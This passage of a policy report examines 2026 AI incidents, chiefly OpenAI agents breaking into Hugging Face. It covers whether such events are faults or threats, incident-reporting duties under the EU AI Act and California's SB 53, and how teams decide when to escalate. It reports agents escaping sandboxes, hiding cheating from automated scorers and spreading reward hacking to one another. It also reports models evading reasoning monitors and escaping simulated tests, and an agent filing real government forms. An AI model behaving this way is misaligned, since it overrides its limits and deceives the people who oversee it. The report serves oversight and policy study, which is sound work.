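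An estimate based on access alone will be too high, because it includes everything the agents could have used, when they were mostly pursuing a test score. But agents also do damage that serves no aim, so an estimate based on their apparent aims could be too low. For example, the overload in early July took down OpenAI's internal service, which didn't benefit the agents or anyone else.

The best protection against mistaking a fault for a threat, or a threat for a fault, is a written threat model. For the Hugging Face incident to have become a catastrophe under California law, agents would have had to reach a system on which lives or very large sums depended, get past its defences, and go unnoticed long enough to cause the harm. July's events are evidence that similar models can do some of this against some targets. They provide little evidence about power grids or hospitals, which an investigator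 would have to assess separately.

### Does it depend on an unusual set-up?

If a behaviour appears only under rare conditions, avoiding those conditions may be enough to fix it. OpenAI's technical report takes roughly this position. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

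The 100-fold drop under production settings is the strongest evidence in this case for a fault. It suggests that a model's instructions and the software around it largely determine whether the tendency appears. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" fall by that much, so a smaller drop may be typical. Many attacks could also remain after a large drop. If half of all attempts at very hard tasks led to an attack, a 100-fold drop would cut the rate to 0.5%, and 10,000 such attempts would still produce 50 attacks.

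The conditions may not be rare either. AISI's incident involved a different test at a different organisation, and the worst behaviour came from a different company's model. AISI also once accidentally set an impossible hacking task. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents built by large AI companies acted against users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

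Impossible tasks also turn up in ordinary work. One of the earliest signs at OpenAI came in May, in a spreadsheet training exercise where an agent tried to break through its restrictions to get linked files that it needed but could not open. Office workers run into dead links every week, so an agent left to finish a job overnight may routinely face situations that would be unusual for a chatbot answering questions.

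### Cheating that spreads between agents

The set-up also includes other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured their effect in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions for each experiment before running it.

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent would either submit correct code and fail or report the problem, while a cheating agent would write code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

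When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

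Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work in the record still cheated. When the record also noted that an audit had overturned the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment where the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

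Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The habit was much weaker outside the setting where it formed. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid's models never changed, and most of the effect disappeared with the conversation, whereas the Anthropic researchers changed the model itself through training, so the effect persisted from task to task.

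Vaid's results support "fault" because much of the initial cheating was due to a single sentence in the instructions, which anyone could delete. But they also support "threat", since a developer who tested each agent alone would have seen a low rate of cheating and missed what happened in a group. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted cheat, and every task was a harmless programming problem, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of work.

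The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents in July were unlikely to find the unauthorised channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by choosing which agents would see a cheat, so the difference between the groups must come from what they saw. This makes it more likely that the July messages had some effect of their own, though nobody can say how much.

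### When tests and written reasoning mislead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, which can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is in use. OpenAI's evaluations left out safeguards that customers' versions have, so they probably exaggerated the danger to customers. Tests can also understate the danger, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

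Researchers can disagree about why newer models behave better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes separate analyses by AISI and Anthropic of the July incident at AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether improved training or recognition of the test explained the improvement. If training explains it, the developer has partly repaired a fault, but if the newer models merely recognised the test, their good results are weak evidence of how they would behave in use.

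In July, the agents' written reasoning helped investigators choose between explanations. OpenAI found that the models wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, so it expects its monitors would have caught them. Investigators may not keep this advantage. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

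One reason is that models need to write less down. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told.

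Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace monitoring its reasoning. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had switched off the safeguards on this pre-release version. The monitor detected nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

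Incriminating reasoning is still good evidence of misalignment, as when a model writes "this is unauthorized" and carries on. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence than it was a year ago. A model that does the same thing without comment may have misunderstood its task, or it may not have needed to write its reasoning down.

### What would settle a disputed case

The most useful step is to rerun the same model, changing one condition at a time. For the Hugging Face incident, the conditions would be whether the task can be solved, whether other agents are present, how much reasoning the model may do, and whether it has its production safeguards. Two options for each give 16 combinations. If attacks appeared only with unsolvable tasks and no safeguards, that would strongly support OpenAI's "outlier" explanation. If they appeared at some rate in most of the 16 combinations, the explanation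 would be hard to defend. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 runs without an attack.

A second experiment would test the explanation based on training. Developers could take a copy of the model from before cheating began to earn rewards, repeat the training without those rewards, and compare the result with the original model. If the new model stopped attacking surrounding systems, even in tasks unlike any in its training, the rewards were probably the cause and removing them would be a real repair. If it behaved well only on tasks that resembled its training, or found a way round each new restriction, engineers would have fixed only some symptoms, and the case for treating the model as a threat would be stronger. Repeating the training would be expensive, but developers could get a first indication from a smaller model.

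Outsiders would have to design or check these tests, because the developer has an interest in the results and may have trained the model on similar tests. METR has asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The July investigators had OpenAI's records and could question its staff, but training was outside their scope. OpenAI has quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The tests remain possible only if OpenAI keeps the weights and training data and agrees to the testing.

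## Which incidents must be reported, and which are missed

Outsiders learned of the July 2026 break-in because Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, and because OpenAI chose to explain it five days later. Reporting laws are supposed to make such disclosures compulsory. Two were in force at the time, but California's arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and whether the EU's did depends on how broadly one reads "serious incident".

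### The EU's definition and its two duties

The AI Act defines "serious incident" once, in Article 3(49). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised its terms as vague. It covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
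- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Incident" and "malfunctioning" are alternatives. A hospital's dosing assistant malfunctions when it displays the wrong dose. A hiring tool that ranks women lower because it learned from an employer's past decisions may be working as designed. On a natural reading, the second case is still an incident if it breaches anti-discrimination law, so a provider cannot avoid reporting it by showing that the software worked as intended.

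Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. But an incident meets the definition only if the system has led to harm, so the warning usually comes after the harm has occurred. If a nurse catches the dosing assistant's mistake before it harms a patient, the provider doesn't have to report it.

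The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* says the deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. If a child died after a wrong dose, the assistant's maker could therefore meet the deadline before its engineers had found the faulty code.

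The European Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 and expected the duty to apply from August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has since issued a final version. The EU has since postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, so Article 73 probably covers few systems, if any, before December 2027.

Article 55 separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. This duty is already in force. The Commission has published a form for these reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. But legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they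 added the rules for general-purpose models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

### Critical safety incidents in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds:

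1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

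Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in California but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would often not have to report the theft to the state.

California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

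The reports can be very short. According to LawAI, they contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. California also exempted the reports from its public-records law, so the public gets only an annual summary.

### The break-in under state law

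No one died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of incident could therefore apply, and it has three elements.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve their tasks. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had worked hard to hide evidence of cheating from the automated scorer. A lawyer could still argue that fooling a scoring program is different from deceiving the company that runs it, but the deception element looks stronger than it did in July.

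KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena interpret this exception more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their interpretation fits the wording better because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

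**Increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential damage somewhat, and this incident was many steps away from mass deaths. But OpenAI itself publicly called the incident a "warning shot", which would make it awkward for the company to tell a regulator that nothing material had changed.

It is also unclear whether the law applies, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI notes that public information does not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in was above that threshold.

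A company must report an incident only if all three conditions hold. If a lawyer gave each condition a 60% chance of holding, and the conditions were independent, the chance that all three held would be about 22%. The company could therefore think each condition more likely than not to hold and still conclude that it probably had no duty to report.

OpenAI found its first evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired around 2 or 3 August. The evidence of deception came after that deadline, from an investigation that METR and Redwood published later that month. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report an incident only after establishing what it means, although the purpose of a report is to help people find that out.

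California officials also concluded that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### The break-in under EU law

The incident does not clearly fit any of the EU's four harms either. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI found nothing on the public record to suggest a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Serious harm to property is also a poor fit, because "property" in rules for AI systems appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. A literal reading of the definition excludes many cyberattacks, however large.

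The Commission has tried to fix this through interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights outside its developer's control. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Neither document is binding, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and it says it will follow its guidelines.

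The purpose of the reporting duty supports the broad reading. The duty exists to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks. Cyber offence is one of the four risks in the Code, and a rule that left out cyberattacks would leave the Office uninformed about it. The EU's Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording. The argument against the broad reading is that legislators listed four harms and did not include cyberattacks. A company facing large fines can reasonably expect to be able to tell from the law itself what it must report.

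Even on the broad reading, OpenAI's duty to report depends on how other terms are interpreted. "Cybersecurity breach related to the model" might mean only attacks on a model. LawAI thinks it also covers attacks by one, since a model that copies its own weights is both the attacker and the target. The breach must also be "serious", which the guidelines do not define. LawAI would count the agents' escape from isolation and their number, about 1,200, as signs that the breach was serious.

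The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, at about the time the escape began. Because the definition includes indirect causes, LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that week, the duty to report would have been much less certain, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

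### What the companies reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. In May 2026, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI had to report neither incident on the literal reading, but may well have had to report both on the broad one.

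Other disclosures were late or incomplete. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered the breach a month before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. It has not said whether it told the AI Office. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

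*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported to the US government about one of its own models. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. No state's definition of a critical safety incident comes close to covering this, but the incident is informative because the model acted on a live government system when a test broke.

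The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A court ruling on such a case could settle what "serious incident" means for models, but probably not for years.

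### A stress test with ten incidents

A few months before the break-in, Gomez and colleagues tried to find out whether rules like these catch the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. An assessor asks:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude the area, as many do for military uses?
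3. Did the model help with a mass-casualty weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

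A "yes" to the third question is enough to escalate a case, even if nobody has been hurt. The researchers then walked ten incidents through the criteria:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
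| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
| A platform for AI agents exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
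| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

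The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause but less well for gradual harm. The Grok images and the psychological harm both scored mid-range in several categories on the researchers' scale but reached "severe" in none. The researchers escalated them only because they assessed many small cases together, which other assessors might not have done. Discarding the school shooting is also uncomfortable, because a regulator would probably want to know if a company's own systems had flagged someone who later killed people.

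Gomez and colleagues used these cases to identify four weaknesses in the EU's and California's rules. One is that the rules require a report only once harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or notice that its weights have been taken, without learning whether harm followed. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

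The rules also apply to each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might count as a moderate harm to one person, and under SB 53's single-incident requirement these harms cannot be added together.

Some thresholds are too vague to apply, while others are precise but extremely high. The EU's fundamental-rights test would require a developer to list every relevant legal obligation and work out how a violation of each would appear in its data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to apply, but a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm to some of them would fall below both. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, has thresholds in between, such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration of 24 hours, or a cost of €100,000.

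The fourth weakness is that every rule is written for events with a beginning and an end, so ongoing harm never triggers a report. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. No reporting deadline applies to such a slow increase.

The test gives some evidence of how a rule can fail, but it can't be used to estimate what share of incidents the laws miss. The researchers picked the ten cases to cover different risks, and they tested their own criteria, not the laws. Even if a law had missed three of ten randomly drawn cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 7% to 65%.

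### Reporting events before anyone is hurt

The most direct remedy is to base reporting on events a developer can observe rather than on harm. In its recommendations for SB 53, LawAI proposes that developers report four kinds of event whether or not harm follows: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident would clearly fall into two of these categories, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents had been deceptive. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, and let the state add categories without passing another law.

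A list of events will still omit whatever nobody has thought of, so LawAI adds near misses and any other incident the developer considers important for public safety, public health or national security. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, also recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the worst cases and set rules on what data developers must preserve, which matter because a short report is much more useful if the logs behind it still exist.

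Under DORA, financial firms must combine incidents that have the same root cause. Suppose one software fault locks 30,000 of a bank's clients out of their accounts in each of four weeks. Together the four incidents pass the 100,000-client threshold, though none would alone. Combining AI incidents this way is difficult because investigators often need weeks to find a root cause, and similar incidents may occur at companies that do not share data. A regulator could first group reports by what happened, then regroup them by cause once the cause is known.

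Alarms triggered by changes in the rate of reports suit harms that are reported often. A regulator that normally receives four reports a month of one kind of harm will receive eight or more in about 5% of months by chance, so an alarm set at eight would have almost an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. If the regulator normally receives 400, a jump to 800 could hardly be chance. Rate alarms could therefore work for psychological harm among hundreds of millions of users, but they would be almost useless for break-ins by AI agents, which regulators have to examine one at a time.

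All these duties depend on people being willing to report. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties, and LawAI points to aviation as a precedent. But a company could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of recklessness, so the protection would have to exclude serious misconduct. Employees need protection too, because they may know about incidents their employer has decided not to report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of employees it protects.

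### The case against wider duties

More reports could make the important ones harder to find. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of a 2025 research paper, puts near misses at about 300 times the number of harmful events. At that ratio, if regulators expected 20 harmful AI incidents a year, they would also expect 6,000 near misses, or about 16 a day. The ratio is a rough guide at best, since it does not come from AI.

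AI development may produce even more reports. Models quite often try to get round restrictions during training. If every successful attempt counted as "circumvention of controls", a large developer might have to report thousands. The Hugging Face incident alone could produce one report or 1,200, depending on whether reports are counted by incident or by agent. A workable rule would need to separate attempts that stayed within the test environment from those that reached outside it. Developers could send a monthly count of the contained attempts and an individual report on each of the others.

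Cost is a weaker objection to reporting incidents than to finding them, because a report needs only a date and a few sentences. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such requirements could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller rivals. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

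Requiring companies to report the incidents they find may also encourage them to search less thoroughly. LawAI would therefore require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures, though an official would have to judge what is reasonable. Companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, received questions from the AI Office after disclosing their incidents. Mandatory reporting reduces that disadvantage only if regulators can catch companies that don't comply.

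Early reports can also distract engineers who are still trying to stop an attack, and detailed ones can reveal flaws that other attackers could use. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the incident. For less urgent matters, they prefer periodic reports under clear confidentiality rules. These are reasonable answers to the practical objections, but they do not solve the problem of volume, because government officials must still read the reports and recognise the few that matter.

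### What has come of the proposals

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety laws, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026),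 they include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model.

These recommendations would need legislation to take effect. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow and wrote that no AI breakout had clearly met it. Until legislators act, it will remain unclear whether a Californian developer would have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. Essentially the same definition is about to take effect in New York and Illinois.

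The US federal government has moved faster but with less legal force. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. If Washington adopts binding rules, California's SB 53 lets the state recognise federal reporting standards at least as strict as its own. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules.

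### Data that would show whether the rules work

A regulator can learn little from the number of reports alone. If California's annual summary listed no critical safety incidents, developers might have been careful, they might have failed to report, or the definition might have excluded everything that happened. To tell these explanations apart, the state would need a second list of incidents from people who do not depend on the companies' reports, such as victims, journalists and outside testers.

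Suppose a regulator has 30 reports, an outside list has 20 incidents of the same kind, and 12 incidents appear on both. The reports then cover 60% of the outside list. If the two lists are independent, the reports also cover about 60% of all incidents, so there were about 50 in total and about 20 went unreported. Famous incidents tend to appear on both lists, so the number unreported would probably be higher. METR's 44 incidents could serve as a first outside list, once someone had removed the cases too minor for any law to cover.

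Regulators could also record who noticed each incident first, how long the developer took to report it, and whether the report led anyone to fix or stop anything. A high share of incidents first noticed by victims would suggest that developers' own monitoring was poor. If hardly any near-miss reports led to a repair or a warning to other developers, the critics who fear overload would have a strong case.

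To find incidents that nobody had noticed, auditors would have to draw a random sample of test and training runs from a developer's logs and look for events that met the legal definition. When they found an unreported incident, they would need to check whether the developer had missed it or had chosen not to report it, because better monitoring would solve only the first problem.

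## Whether misclassification sends oversight to the wrong place

A developer can report an incident only after someone on its staff has decided that it is more than a routine defect. If that person mistakes a threat for a fault, engineers repair the visible damage and the danger remains. After the opposite mistake, the company halts useful work, and investigators may spend weeks on something a programmer could have fixed in an afternoon. With the same evidence, a team can make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so it has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a threat.

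### How sure to be before escalating

Let p be the probability that a problem is a threat, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A team that escalates wastes F if the problem turns out to be a fault, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. A team that leaves the problem in the repair queue loses M if it turns out to be a threat, an expected loss of pM. Escalating is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

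p > F / (F + M)

Suppose escalating means halting a large model's tests for two weeks, which costs $10 million, and a missed threat would do $10 billion of damage. The team should then escalate whenever the probability of a threat is above 10 / (10 + 10,000), or about 0.1%. If it is 99.8% sure that the problem is a fault, it should still escalate, because the remaining 0.2% chance of a threat is above that threshold.

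Testing each defect gives the team a better estimate of p. If one defect in 1,000 is a threat, 100,000 defects include 100 threats. A test that catches 90% of threats (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of faults (its false-positive rate) will flag 90 of the threats and 4,995 of the 99,900 faults. Only about 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged cases are threats, but that is still almost 18 times the threshold, so the team should escalate every flagged case. Of the 94,915 cases that the test clears, 10 are threats. That is about 0.01%, which is below the threshold, so the team can leave all the cleared cases to the engineers.

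The answer changes with the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss (M) | Escalate above | Flagged case (1.8%) | Cleared case (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9% | Repair | Repair |
| $1 billion | 1% | Escalate | Repair |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Escalate | Repair |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | Escalate | Escalate, but only just |

Flagged cases are worth escalating only if a miss would cost at least about $555 million. If a miss would cost $100 billion, the team should escalate even the cases the test has cleared, which makes the test pointless. Anyone free to choose M can therefore justify any alarm, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies based on guessed probabilities and damage for much the same reason. The formula is more useful for sorting one company's queue, where staff can check the base rate and the test's accuracy against past cases, than for deciding how much a country should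 spend to prevent catastrophes.

The formula also assumes that escalation always prevents the damage. If it works only one time in ten, the threshold in the $10 billion case rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A cheaper response lowers the threshold. If pausing one test for an hour costs $10,000, the threshold for a $10 billion loss falls to one in a million, so a team can justify pausing on very weak evidence.

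OpenAI adopted a system like this after the Hugging Face incident. Fast detectors check everything a monitored model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which page staff about the worst. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Checking in stages removes many false alarms. If the team in the example ran a second, independent test of the same accuracy on its 5,085 flagged cases, 81 threats and about 250 faults would remain, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. But the second test would also miss nine threats that the first had caught.

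### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had at least three opportunities to escalate before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel and agents reaching the internet without permission.

The next opportunity came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that responders traced it to agents using the message channel, and that on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Responders opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and closed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

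OpenAI took the July outage seriously, but its staff handled it as a security and infrastructure problem. They asked which weaknesses to close, and once they had closed them, the work could continue. If they had treated it as a problem with the models' behaviour, they would have had to ask whether to keep running those models. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message channel or understand what the agents' communication meant.

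Dividing evidence among teams can hide a threat even when each team judges its own part correctly. Suppose the initial odds of a threat are one to 1,000, and each of the three signs is five times as common with threats as with faults. A team that knows of one sign should put the probability of a threat at about 0.5%, and a team that knows of all three should put it at about 11% if the signs are independent. If the threshold for stopping work is 1%, three teams that each know of one sign would continue, but a single team that knows of all three would stop. The real signs came from related activity, so together they were weaker evidence than in this example, but still stronger than any one of them alone.

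The research model that did most of the damage was trained while the unauthorised channel was available, so intervening in May might have changed what it learned as well as prevented the break-in. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Greenblatt and the two METR investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the May sighting comes from OpenAI alone.

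The label was one of several causes. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, its monitors were not running on these tests, and the company was in a hurry. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. They may have understood the warning and accepted the risk, in which case a better classification scheme would not have helped.

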